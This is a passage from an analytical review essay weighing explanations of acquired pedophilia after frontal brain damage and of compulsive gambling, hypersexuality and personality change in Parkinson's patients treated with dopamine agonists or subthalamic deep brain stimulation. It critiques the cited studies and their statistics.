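The way the patients offend also suggests weak restraint. Most men who abuse children choose a private place, prepare the offense and try to keep the child silent. Camperio Ciani, Scarpazza and Battaglia (2019), in *Profiling acquired pedophilic behavior*, looked for a different pattern in 22 published cases of acquired pedophilia. They then examined 66 closed cases from courts in four northern Italian cities, all convictions for offenses against children aged 13 or younger. In seven, the trial had established a neurological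 cause.

A computer sorted the 66 men into groups of 41 and 25 by their similarity on 17 characteristics, and all seven neurological cases fell into the smaller group. The table lists six features that were typical of the published cases and significantly more common in the smaller Italian group. Where the total is below 22, the remaining reports didn't give the information.

| Feature | Published acquired cases | Smaller Italian group (25 men, including the 7 neurological cases) | Larger Italian group (41 men) |
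|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 10 of 10 | 80% | 29% |
| No attempt at concealment | 11 of 12 | 84% | 17% |
| Ready confession | 8 of 8 | 40% | 2% |
| Sense of guilt | 6 of 8 | 32% | 0% |
| No earlier sexual offense | 18 of 18 | 100% | 51% |
| Over 50 years old | 17 of 22 | 64% | 20% |

Camperio Ciani and colleagues report that three features (no concealment, confession and age) together account for 64.5 percent of the variation in which group a man fell into. But the computer had used the same features to form the groups. The neurological diagnosis also seems to have been among the 17 characteristics it used, which would have helped to put the seven diagnosed men in the same group. The other 18 men in that group never had a neurological examination. Camperio Ciani and colleagues suspect that some had an undetected brain disease, but they may have been older men who acted when an opportunity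 arose. With only seven confirmed cases, the profile is a good reason to order a brain scan but can't support much more.

The profile is some evidence against the idea that disease only adds a new attraction and leaves the rest of the mind healthy. A man who had a new and shameful desire but was still cautious would presumably hide it, as other offenders do, yet the pediatrician left the door open. The profile is compatible with Sartori's theory that one injury redirects desire while another weakens restraint. It doesn't help us choose between a hidden desire and a broken filter, since a man could lose his caution in either case. Some patients also don't fit the profile, such as the Virginia schoolteacher, who collected pornography in secret when his tumor grew back.

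### Knowing that it is wrong

Some patients know that what they are doing is wrong and do it anyway. *Out-of-Control Sexual Behavior in an Orbitofrontal Cortex-Damaged Elderly Patient* describes a 75-year-old former carpenter, a religious man who did charity work for his parish. When he was alone and met younger women, he felt a strong desire and couldn't stop himself from making advances. He was ashamed, because this went against principles he described as very rigorous. A scan showed damage in the right orbitofrontal region. He scored normally on a standard questionnaire for impulsiveness and on a short test of frontal lobe function.

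His doctors attributed his loss of control to brain damage from a fall in 1966. But his advances began only about a year before he saw the doctors in 2008, some four decades after the fall, so something else must also have changed. He was pursuing adult women, so his case doesn't involve a new kind of target either.

This combination of intact moral knowledge and lost control may not be typical of acquired pedophilia, although it features prominently in discussions of the condition. Costa and colleagues reviewed 21 patients who had offended against children only after a neurological disease began. All 19 patients whose reports had enough detail to judge impulse control were impulsive, in daily life as well as in the offense. But only 6 of the 16 patients whose reports covered moral understanding grasped that their actions were wrong.

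A man may therefore confess readily because he feels guilty or because he sees nothing to conceal. Camperio Ciani and colleagues write that one patient, apparently the pediatrician, felt strong guilt only after surgeons had removed his tumor. Offenses against adults show a similar contrast. *Sexual assault by a gynecologist with two frontal lobe meningiomas* describes a respected doctor in his seventies who assaulted a patient during an examination. She said he behaved as if he did not realize it was inappropriate.

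Costa and colleagues conclude that disinhibition alone may not make someone offend against a child. A man who loses control but still knows right from wrong can avoid children and seek help, as many men with lifelong pedophilia do. They think the people most at risk have lost both restraint and moral understanding. This would help explain why so few people with failing judgment offend. *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline*, a nationwide Finnish study, found that criminal behavior of any kind was quite rare in people with dementia. But losing moral understanding isn't required, because the six patients who still knew right from wrong also offended.

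Some patients know that an act is wrong but can't stop themselves. Joyal, drawing on Gilbert and Focquaert's *Rethinking responsibility in offenders with acquired paedophilia* (2015), writes that courts commonly hold such patients responsible because their insight is intact, but he argues that their damaged control should reduce their responsibility. The specialists whom Scarpazza and colleagues surveyed agreed that a brain lesion isn't enough for an insanity defense, and that experts should examine each defendant's impulse control and moral reasoning separately. They would send people with acquired pedophilia to a secure place for treatment instead of to jail. Costa and colleagues cite the legal principle that someone who can't control an act may still have controlled the conditions that led to it. Under that principle, a man who knew about his urges might be held responsible for seeking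 out children's company.

### Unmeasured attractions and missing women

The most serious weakness in the case for a lost brake is that many reports describe what patients did but not their fantasies or arousal. Psychiatric definitions make this omission easy. Under the American manual, six months of repeated sexual behavior with children can be enough for a diagnosis, without evidence that the person prefers children or fantasizes about them. Joyal suspects that many patients acted without corresponding fantasies, and recommends that doctors ask patients about their fantasies.

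He is right that acts alone can't establish a new attraction, but they can't rule one out either. His data don't support his conclusion that the cases involve no true modification of sexual interest, because hardly anyone measured sexual interest. Signs of impulsiveness don't show that desire was unchanged, since a patient could have both a weaker brake and a new desire.

Other research suggests that restraint affects whether people act on an attraction more than whether they have one. Costa and colleagues pooled 34 studies of men whose offending had no known neurological cause, comparing almost 2,000 of them with about 2,100 others. The offenders did slightly worse on tests of inhibition, often by a few thousandths of a second in reaction time, whether or not they had a diagnosis of pedophilia. Men with pedophilia who have never offended generally show no such weakness. If poor restraint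 doesn't ordinarily accompany attraction to children, it is harder to see how losing restraint would produce that attraction.

One case in Joyal's collection is especially hard to explain as a lost brake. After a head injury that bruised the base of the left frontal lobe and both temporal lobes, a patient in early adulthood became more sexually interested in children but could still control their behavior and committed no offense. Costa and colleagues left this patient out of their review because they were studying offenders. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a review limited to offenders will mostly include people who couldn't restrain themselves.

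Nearly all the patients are men, which is also odd. Brain damage weakens restraint in women too, so if that were enough, the literature should include more women. The hidden-desire version explains this easily, because attraction to children is much rarer in women and few of them would have such a desire to release. Joyal acknowledges the problem and suggests that testosterone or genes linked to sex drive may influence what happens when inhibition fails, or that damage to deeper structures such as the amygdala and hypothalamus distinguishes the patients who approach children.

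Part of the imbalance may come from how men behave when restraint weakens, regardless of the target. *Criminal minds in dementia*, a meta-analysis, found that men were generally overrepresented among people whose dementia led to behavior that could break the law. The 1947 report of 24 men also adds to the imbalance in Joyal's total, though without it there would still be only one woman among 40 patients. She was 39 and had multiple sclerosis, with damage in the frontal and temporal lobes, the hypothalamus and several other areas. She had no known earlier interest in children. Her advances extended to minors of both sexes, and she developed several other new sexual behaviors, which is roughly what weakened restraint would produce.

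## The view that stimulation and dopamine drugs turn up wanting in general

Some patients understand what they are doing and dislike it, but their urges have become too strong to resist, including the two in Mendez and Shapira's series who were taking medication for Parkinson's disease. Their urges seem more naturally explained by a general change in motivation than by a new desire or a loss of self-control. A drug or an electrode may change how strongly people learn from rewards, or how readily they act, without making them want any particular thing. Their habits and surroundings then determine what they pursue, so one man might gamble while another with the same change in his brain takes clocks apart all night.

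### How a losing bet can come to look good

Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an outcome is better than expected and briefly fall quiet when it is worse, as *Risky decision-making and affective features of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* explains. Researchers call the gap between the outcome and the expectation the reward prediction error. For a gamble that is over in one step, it is

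*d* = *r* − *V*

where *r* is the payoff and *V* is the value the person has learned to expect. After each bet, the person's new expectation is

*V* + *a* × *d*

where *a* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one surprise moves the expectation.

Suppose a bet wins 0.5 with probability 0.4 and loses 0.5 with probability 0.6, so that it costs the player 0.1 on average. A newcomer starts with *V* = 0 and has a learning rate of 0.1. If he wins, *d* is 0.5 and *V* rises to 0.05. If he then loses, *d* is −0.55 and *V* falls to −0.005. After many bets, *V* hovers around the point where the upward and downward revisions cancel out:

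0.4 × (0.5 − *V*) = 0.6 × (*V* + 0.5)

The solution is *V* = −0.1, which is what the bet is really worth, and he learns to leave it alone.

Now suppose he has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, and something halves the rate for bad ones. The 0.6 on the right becomes 0.3, and *V* settles near +0.07. He still loses as often as before, but the bet now seems worth taking. The bet's value turns positive once the rate for bad surprises drops below two-thirds of the rate for good ones.

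Dopamine agonists could produce this imbalance, because they stimulate dopamine receptors whether or not the neurons are firing. When the neurons stop firing after a loss, the drug keeps stimulating the receptors, so the brain barely registers the loss. *Dopaminergic Medication Modulates Learning from Feedback and Error-Related Negativity in Parkinson's Disease* uses this mechanism to explain why patients on a stable dose of an agonist learned poorly from negative feedback. They learned poorly with or without levodopa, the other main Parkinson's drug, which the brain converts into dopamine.

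*Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease* describes the standard experiment on this question, which uses pairs of Japanese characters. The participant picks one character from each pair, and the computer responds "correct" or "incorrect" partly at random. In the easiest pair, one character is correct 80 percent of the time, and in the hardest, 60 percent. Participants can learn a pair by choosing the character that is usually correct or by avoiding the one that is usually incorrect. Michael Frank and his colleagues found that Parkinson's patients learned better from bad outcomes when off their medication and better from good outcomes when on it.

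Patients with impulse control disorders seem to have a stronger form of the same bias, according to a review by Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026), *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*. In one task, participants had to learn when to hold back a response, with no reward for getting it right. Healthy people learned quickly, while patients with these disorders stayed at chance level.

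Some results complicate this theory. *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* reports that the dopamine agonist pramipexole made people addicted to stimulants learn more from good outcomes and less from bad ones, as the theory predicts. But amisulpride, known mainly for blocking dopamine receptors, had the same effects, and neither drug changed how healthy volunteers learned from good outcomes. So greater stimulation of dopamine receptors probably doesn't always increase learning from rewards.

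Unequal learning rates also distort the learned values of uncertain rewards only. If a slice of cake is equally good every time, *V* ends up at its true value whatever the rates are. The model therefore explains gambling much better than binge eating. To increase eating and sex as well, the drugs would have to do something more. They might make people weigh benefits more heavily than costs when they choose, which Herz and colleagues think dopamine does, or they might make cues trigger stronger "wanting", in Robinson and Berridge's sense. Brain scans give the second idea some support. When patients with impulse control disorders see cues for rewards, they release more dopamine in the ventral striatum than other Parkinson's patients do.

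The equation also implies that a taste for gambling should outlast the drug, because *V* changes only when the person places a bet. A patient who stops taking the agonist and stops gambling on the same day still has a *V* of +0.07, and would have to keep betting and losing, with normal learning rates, to bring it back to −0.1. Consistent with this, patients who choose badly in a laboratory gambling task continue to do so when researchers briefly take them off their medication.

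### Acting before the evidence is in

Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus seems to affect a later stage, when the person commits to an action. In the simplest version of the threshold model that Herz and colleagues use, the total evidence starts at zero and drifts noisily toward the better option at an average speed *v*. The person chooses that option if the total reaches +*b* and the worse one if it reaches −*b*. With noise of standard size, the chance of a wrong choice is

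1 / (1 + *e*^(2*bv*))

With *v* and *b* both equal to 1, the person is wrong about 12 percent of the time. If *b* falls to 0.5, errors rise to about 27 percent, and the average decision takes less than a third as long.

Lowering the threshold makes people hasty and error-prone, but they still favor the better option, picking it more than half the time however low the threshold goes. Unequal learning rates can make them favor a losing bet, so the two mechanisms should lead to different problems.

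When two options are almost equally attractive, areas in the frontal cortex detect the conflict and signal the subthalamic nucleus through a fast, direct connection. The nucleus then briefly holds back movement. DBS appears to disrupt this pause. *Action Initiation in the Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* summarizes an early experiment by Frank's group in which stimulation made patients respond faster on high-conflict choices, where people normally slow down. The proportion of poor choices stayed the same.

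Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but narrow. In three studies, patients did a task in which a signal's position could conflict with the correct response. In two of them, stimulation increased errors among the fastest responses on conflicting trials but not among slower ones. The third found a similar pattern that wasn't statistically significant. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Induces Impulsive Responses*, London, Pourfar and Mogilner (2019) tested eight patients with sounds and found the predicted drop in performance only on left-sided trials. The threshold normally falls during a long decision, which keeps people from deliberating indefinitely. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease*, Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018) found that stimulation left this fall unchanged when there was no conflict, time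 pressure or reward.

Herz and colleagues conclude that stimulation shortens deliberation without changing how people weigh benefits and costs, while dopamine drugs change the weighing without shortening deliberation. They illustrate the danger of shorter deliberation with a patient who has poor balance and gets up from a chair too quickly. Haste might even make some patients more cautious, because people who decide quickly tend to fall back on habit, and people with Parkinson's disease are habitually cautious.

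The effects of the drugs and of stimulation don't separate quite this neatly. In the beads task, participants draw beads from a hidden container and guess which of two containers it is, and they can pay to draw more beads before guessing. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that patients on agonists draw too few beads before guessing, while DBS makes no difference. Perhaps the threshold for pressing a button and the patience to gather information over several draws are separate things, both called "impulsivity".

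### Mania after subthalamic stimulation

Some patients become manic in the first days or weeks after the operation. This looks far more like a general rise in wanting than anything in the reaction-time experiments does. Their mood becomes elevated or irritable, their thoughts race, they sleep little, and they pursue more goals than usual. Some gamble or drive dangerously, according to *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus in Parkinson's disease*.

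Estimates of how often mania follows deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus (STN) depend on how carefully doctors look for it. Chopra, Tye and colleagues (2012), in *Underlying Neurobiology and Clinical Correlates of Mania Status-Post Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, cite a rate of 4 percent from a review of 82 studies with almost 1,400 patients. Those studies had no standard way of assessing psychiatric symptoms. Prange, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Mania induced by STN-DBS*, followed 111 consecutive patients for a year and found mania in 18 of them (16 percent), 17 of whom were men.

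Patients may not recognize the change in themselves. Scanferla and Djamshidian list poor insight among the features that often accompany raised mood in patients on dopamine drugs. *The Psychiatric and Neuropsychiatric Symptoms After Subthalamic Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports that after DBS, spouses commonly complain that the patient "is no longer himself", and that they tend to notice even symptoms that are too mild for doctors to diagnose easily.

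The position of the active contact, the part of the electrode that delivers the current, seems to matter most. Surgeons aim for the upper, outer part of the nucleus, which deals with movement. The lower, inner part, called ventromedial, connects with circuits for emotion and motivation. Chopra and colleagues collected 17 well-documented cases of mania or its milder form, hypomania, and 14 of these patients had ventromedial contacts, as did 15 of the 18 patients in Prange and colleagues' cohort.

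Five of Chopra's cases are the best evidence, because doctors could bring on the mania by stimulating through a lower contact and end it by switching to a higher one. But in these patients, nine of the ten contacts that caused mania were slightly below the nucleus, in the substantia nigra, which contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. Stimulation there may have increased dopamine release more or less directly. In that case, the mania would have much the same cause as the urges of patients on dopamine drugs, and little to do with decision thresholds.

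Chopra and colleagues also associate mania with settings above 3 volts. This is plausible, since a higher voltage spreads the current to more tissue, and in pigs, raising the voltage from 3 to 7 volts steadily increased dopamine release. But at least five of the 17 patients became manic at 2 volts or less, so high voltage isn't necessary. Mania probably depends on whether the current reaches the wrong tissue. *Diagnosis and management strategies used in series of Parkinson's disease patients* (Spiegel, Weinstein and colleagues, 2019) describes three men whose mood rose abruptly once the stimulation passed a certain level. Their symptoms returned when doctors went back to the earlier settings.

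Mania usually begins soon after the operation. In Chopra's cases, 11 of the 17 patients became manic within four days, though a few late cases raised the average delay to 18 days. One patient's symptoms began on the second day, before anyone had switched the stimulator on. Swelling or a small injury from the electrode probably caused his mania, which cleared up by itself within months. Dopamine medication, the commonly suspected cause, is a poor explanation on its own, because doctors had cut it by 26 to 100 percent in the cases with reported doses.

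Most patients recover when doctors change the settings. Among Chopra's cases, 12 of the 14 with ventromedial contacts improved after a switch to a higher contact, nine of them with no other change to the stimulation. In the cohort studied by Prange and colleagues, 12 of 18 recovered within a month. Their doctors had moved the stimulation upward, reduced or stopped dopamine agonists, and given 12 patients the antipsychotic clozapine, so it isn't clear which change helped most. In a few patients, mania has continued after doctors turned the stimulator off.

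Mania doesn't seem to require Parkinson's disease, since patients who receive subthalamic DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder can become hypomanic too. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* also describes experiments in which stimulation through ventral (lower) contacts made Parkinson's patients seek more risk. But in the study of 15 patients mentioned earlier, stimulating the right side of the nucleus made them take fewer risks, so knowing only that the subthalamic nucleus is being stimulated isn't enough to predict what a patient will do.

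Stimulation in this area doesn't always increase appetite, either. *Transient Perioperative Aggressive Behavior during Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's disease* describes a 57-year-old woman who was awake during surgery. When test pulses reached her left subthalamic nucleus, she became furious, shouted at the neurologists and tried to break free, but still answered their questions correctly. She calmed down somewhat when the surgeons moved the electrode outward.

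### Gambling, sex and shopping after the same operation

In most studies, gambling and compulsive sex decrease after the operation, even though stimulation can make people hasty and occasionally manic. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* combines 12 studies of 582 patients. Before surgery, 28 percent had an impulse control disorder, and six to twelve months afterward 6 percent did. Of the 162 patients affected before surgery, 139 improved. Another 38 patients developed a new disorder, which was usually temporary.

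Studies differ a great deal on how often impulse control disorders resolve or appear after surgery. The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* relies heavily on a prospective study of 217 patients, in which 22 of the 23 existing disorders had disappeared a year after surgery and eight new ones had appeared. *Effects of STN and GPi Deep Brain Stimulation on Impulse Control Disorders* reports much worse results from the records of 159 patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus or in another common target, the globus pallidus. The disorder resolved in only 2 of the 7 patients who already had one, and 17 others developed one after surgery.

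Some of the 17 cases recorded as new after surgery may have begun before it. The records show a disorder before surgery in only 7 of 159 patients, about 4 percent, compared with 28 percent in the pooled studies, which suggests that the records missed many others. Patients may also hide these disorders because they and their families fear that the surgeon will refuse to operate. A doctor who hears about a patient's gambling only at a follow-up visit might then record it as new. This probably doesn't explain all 17 cases.

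Most researchers attribute the improvement to lower drug doses. Stimulation relieves stiffness and slowness, so doctors can prescribe less dopamine medication, and the urges subside. Scanferla and Djamshidian describe a 12-month study in which the early improvement after surgery was largely due to lower doses rather than the stimulation itself. Patients whose doctors reduce doses the most, especially of dopamine agonists, tend to do best.

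The operation can bring on a disorder for several reasons. Doctors may not reduce the agonist enough, which leaves the patient with both the drug's effect on wanting and the electrode's effect on haste. The electrode may be slightly out of place, or its current may spread into the ventromedial part of the nucleus. Younger men and people with certain personality traits are at higher risk. Some patients develop new urges even though their doctors have cut the medication, so the drugs can't fully explain these disorders.

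Some of the best evidence for the general-wanting view comes from patients whose dopamine agonists have been cut too far. Up to half of them become apathetic, depressed or anxious. They want less of everything, rather than losing interest only in one thing, such as slot machines. When the apathy is severe, doctors sometimes have to restart the agonist, and the same drug that makes some patients shop compulsively then restores these patients' interest in ordinary life.

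### Dopamine agonists

There is far more data on drugs than on electrodes. People with newly diagnosed, untreated Parkinson's disease are no more likely than healthy people to have an impulse control disorder, so the disease alone doesn't seem to be responsible. Patients who take only levodopa have a slightly raised risk. The main risk comes from dopamine agonists, and pramipexole has the strongest association with these disorders. Agonists act mainly on D2 and D3 dopamine receptors, and D3 receptors are especially common in the brain's reward circuits.

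The DOMINION survey of 3,090 Parkinson's patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada found that 13.6 percent had an impulse control disorder (also quoted in Demetriades, Rickards and Cavanna, *Impulse Control Disorders Follow Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, 2011). The rate was 17 percent among patients taking dopamine agonists, according to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (2026), so it must have been below 13.6 percent among the rest.

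A survey like this counts only people who have a problem at the time. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed French patients for years. The 411 patients were all within five years of the start of their disease, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*. About 46 percent had an impulse control disorder at some point during the next five years, a much higher figure than the survey's. These disorders were 4.2 times as common in patients who had ever taken an agonist, although the confidence interval is wide (1.8 to 10.1). Higher doses and longer treatment each increased the risk. After patients stopped taking the agonist, the disorders gradually resolved.

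These results are strong evidence that the drugs are a cause. The disorders appear during treatment, become more common at higher doses and fade when treatment ends. But doctors often prefer agonists for younger patients, who are already at higher risk, so age may explain some of the difference between users and non-users.

Parkinson's disease itself may also make patients more prone to developing new desires on dopamine drugs, according to a popular theory. The disease destroys the dopamine supply to the movement circuits earlier than the supply to the reward circuits, so a dose high enough to restore movement may be an overdose for the reward circuits. One way to test this is to study people without Parkinson's who take dopamine agonists for pituitary tumors, mostly tumors that produce too much of the hormone prolactin.

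*A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) found 14 such studies with 1,323 participants. The odds of an impulse control disorder were 2.4 times as high in patients taking an agonist (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 3.2). The table lists five of these studies alongside a Parkinson's cohort from Luxembourg, described in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder in the Luxembourg Parkinson Cohort* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020).

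| Patients | Rate on an agonist | Rate in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease, Luxembourg (2020) | 15.4% | 6.9% (patients not taking one) |
| Pituitary tumors, Australia (2019) | 61.1% | 42.4% (healthy people) |
| Pituitary tumors, China (2022) | 9.8% | 16.7% (patients not taking one), 9.1% (healthy people) |
| Pituitary tumors, Iraq (2024) | 30.0% | 6.7% (healthy people) |
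| Pituitary tumors, United Kingdom (2025) | 46.5% | 18.6% (patients not taking one) |
| Pituitary tumors, Italy (2026) | 15.9% | 6.3% (healthy people) |

The absolute rates mean little, because a questionnaire on which 42 percent of healthy Australians score positive must be picking up a lot of ordinary behavior. The difference between the columns is more informative, and it is in the same direction in every row except the Chinese one, where the untreated group had only 12 patients. So agonists can probably produce these urges without Parkinson's disease, and the overdose theory is at best part of the explanation.

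But the pituitary studies are weak in other ways. Nearly all examined patients only once, relied on what patients said about themselves, and compared groups that differed in more than their medication. Bilbao and colleagues also found no sign that higher doses increased the risk, unlike in the French cohort.

Some behaviors increased more than others. The odds were 3.1 times as high for hypersexuality and 2.5 times as high for punding, which is repetitive, aimless activity such as sorting objects or taking things apart. Gambling and compulsive shopping also seemed more common, but the differences were not statistically significant. The learning equation would lead us to expect the opposite, since it explains gambling best. However, the confidence interval for gambling runs from 0.8 to 4.5, so a large increase is still possible. Part of the increase in sexual behavior may simply be a return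 to a normal sex drive, because excess prolactin suppresses the sex hormones and agonists lower prolactin.

These patients don't generally have trouble inhibiting their responses. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that Parkinson's patients with an active impulse control disorder are often better than other patients, and even healthy people, at stopping a movement they have begun. They also do about as well as other patients at naming the color of a printed word instead of reading it. Other tests of inhibition have given mixed results, but the pattern is quite different from that of the men with frontal damage, who were impulsive in most areas of life.

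*Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease* (2025) reports that 24 of 43 Swedish patients had noticed by themselves that their behavior was related to their medication. But few patients mention the behavior to their doctors, perhaps because they are ashamed. When doctors stop the dopamine agonist, 40 to 80 percent of patients get relief. Some go through a withdrawal syndrome with anxiety, depression and irritability.

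### Why one patient gambles and another paints

If a drug increased wanting for everything, patients should develop several compulsive behaviors together, such as gambling, shopping, eating and painting. About half of those affected do have more than one, but the other half have only one, and some become absorbed in a single hobby.

The learning equation partly explains this. People update *V* only for things they do, so someone who plays cards every Friday can acquire an inflated estimate of cards, but not of slot machines they have never played. Small differences then grow, because the player returns to whatever has seemed rewarding and has fewer evenings left for anything else. A general change in learning can therefore lead to one narrow obsession. In a more dramatic example, the same stimulation made Robinson and Berridge's rats pursue sugar or cocaine, depending on what they encountered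 while it was on.

If this is right, a patient's history should predict what they come to want, and to some extent it does. People who develop a gambling problem on these drugs are more likely to have gambled before or to have relatives who did. In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, patients with these disorders more often had a history of similar problems. Compulsive shopping is more common in women, and gambling and compulsive sexual behavior are more common in men.

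Rates of impulse control disorders also vary between countries, which some researchers attribute to culture. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai area* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found them in only 9 of 217 patients. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder in Southern Brazilian Parkinson's disease patients* (2026) found symptoms in 42 of 90 patients, most often binge eating. But specialists in Shanghai confirmed each case in an interview, while the Brazilian researchers counted symptoms on a questionnaire. Because the methods differ so much, the tenfold difference in rates is weak evidence about the effect of culture.

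This explanation may be too easy to apply after the fact. Almost any patient has something in his past that seems to foreshadow what he ended up doing, and researchers who look for it will usually find it. A better test would be to record patients' hobbies, spending and habits before they start an agonist, have someone predict what each would overdo, and check the predictions a few years later. The long-term cohorts could do this cheaply.

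Some findings would be hard to explain on this view even if its predictions succeeded. Patients with impulse control disorders often take a small reward now over a larger one later, but hypersexual patients were willing to wait longer than other patients to look at erotic pictures for longer, so they seem to have valued sex more highly without being impatient for it. A general increase in wanting could lead to this after months of learning, but by then the patient has a strong and specific desire, and whether the drug "created" it depends partly on what we mean by the word. Mr. B.'s case is harder to explain, because he stopped playing the Rolling Stones when he came to love Johnny Cash.

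Two cases involving cats are even harder for this view to explain. One patient was arrested for maiming and killing dozens of cats after he started taking the agonist ropinirole, and he stopped when he came off the drug. Another, on increasing doses of pramipexole, adopted cats and then felt an uncontrollable urge to kill them, which confused and distressed him. Most people already enjoy food, sex, shopping and the chance of winning money, so it makes sense that a drug could make them want these things too much, but hardly anyone enjoys killing a pet. Either these two patients had some earlier inclination that nobody knew about, or the drugs did more than strengthen existing desires.

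## The view that personality change after stimulation is mostly adjustment and reporting

In all the explanations so far, the damage, the drug or the pulses altered the patient's motivation. This is often hard to establish after DBS for Parkinson's disease. Someone who has been stiff and slow for twelve years, and can suddenly dress himself and drive, will probably behave differently even if the stimulation hasn't changed his desires. His doctors will usually have cut his medication too, and his wife, who used to help him dress, may find that he no longer listens to her.

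Some researchers attribute most reported changes to adjustment, other parts of the treatment, or the way patients and families describe what they see. The best known is the ethicist Frederic Gilbert. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles for evidence that DBS alters personality, identity, autonomy or the sense of self. They found that many ethicists discussed such changes but few researchers had measured them. A few memorable cases, such as a patient who felt like an electric doll, can't show what the treatment usually does. Candidates for DBS often worry about unwanted changes, according to the review *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025), so exaggerated claims could deter people the treatment would help.

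The literature still contains far more argument than data. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) covers 77 texts, of which 65 were reviews or opinion pieces, ten were interview studies and only two contained quantitative data. A search for ethics papers will turn up more opinion than measurement, so these figures understate how much clinicians have measured. Another review, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025), largely agrees with Gilbert. It describes changes in personality and identity as "not the norm" and typically mild and transient, but gives no rates.

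*Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) defines personality as a person's characteristic and fairly stable patterns of "affect, behavior, cognition, and desire". By that definition, a lasting new desire is a personality change. But most studies have measured broad traits such as sociability, which could stay the same in someone who acquires a new desire.

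### How many patients and relatives notice a change

*Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation* (Lewis, Maier and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 27 patients with Parkinson's disease before surgery and again a year later. Six of the 27 (22 percent) felt that their personality had changed. Caregivers noticed changes about twice as often, in 10 of 23 cases. Twelve of 21 patients described a change in mood for the better, while those who described a change for the worse had higher ratings for apathy and anxiety. Patients who had a hypomanic temperament before the operation were more likely to feel changed after it.

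Caregivers may notice more because patients have poor insight into their own behavior. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015) tested this with questionnaires. Of 45 eligible patients in Oslo, 40 took part, answering questions before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Relatives reported that the patients had become less inclined to think before acting, while the patients reported no such change. Pham and colleagues conclude that relatives seem more sensitive to the change. But only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed this questionnaire both times, and the two sets of ratings didn't differ significantly.

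On another questionnaire, with 31 usable pairs of answers, patients scored lower on persistence, meaning that they gave up more easily, and on self-transcendence, which covers spirituality and self-forgetfulness. Their scores for novelty seeking, which includes impulsiveness and extravagance, did not change significantly. Pham and colleagues made at least 17 before-and-after comparisons, and three were significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one. The lowest p-value was 0.006, and the simplest correction for 17 comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.003, so none of the three would remain significant.

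A larger study found changes that patients mostly welcomed. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked patients before surgery to name the three characteristics they most feared losing. Many chose ones such as humor, optimism and friendliness. Forty-nine patients, and a caregiver for each, then rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics before surgery and six and twelve months after it.

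The average ratings rose. At six months, 27 of the 49 patients had changed by at least one standard deviation on at least one characteristic. The characteristic had grown stronger in 23 and weaker in four. Caregivers' ratings were almost the same, with increases in 21 patients and decreases in four.

This is good evidence that DBS seldom takes away what patients value in themselves. It is weaker evidence about new desires, because a man who began to gamble after surgery could still score higher on humor. The study also had no comparison group, and people who have had brain surgery have a reason to believe it was worthwhile. Merner and colleagues think such self-justification is unlikely to have mattered six and twelve months later, but people can justify a big decision to themselves for much longer.

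Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, found more change, and less of it was welcome. Of 17 DBS patients, 12 said they had become less outgoing. Fourteen of their relatives thought the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more anxious and emotionally unstable. Patients and relatives disagreed about agreeableness, which covers warmth and trust. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while four or seven relatives (the paper gives both figures) thought the patient had become less so.

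The high rates come partly from the method. Participants looked back over a median of four years and marked each of 44 characteristics as increased, decreased or unchanged. The researchers counted any net shift as a change in the trait, so a patient could be classified as "less outgoing" because of a single answer out of eight. Most participants came from an earlier group of 67 patients, of whom only 39 returned the questionnaire. People who felt changed may have been more willing to reply.

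### Causes other than the pulses

Scharfenort and colleagues also studied 15 patients without brain electrodes who received levodopa through a pump into the intestine. Ten of them reported becoming less organized and disciplined, compared with 11 of the 17 DBS patients. Eleven of the pump patients' relatives also saw more neuroticism. Much of what people report after DBS could therefore happen without it. The pump group is an imperfect control, though, because a pump changes how steadily the drug reaches the brain, and these patients had typically started treatment much more recently than the DBS patients.

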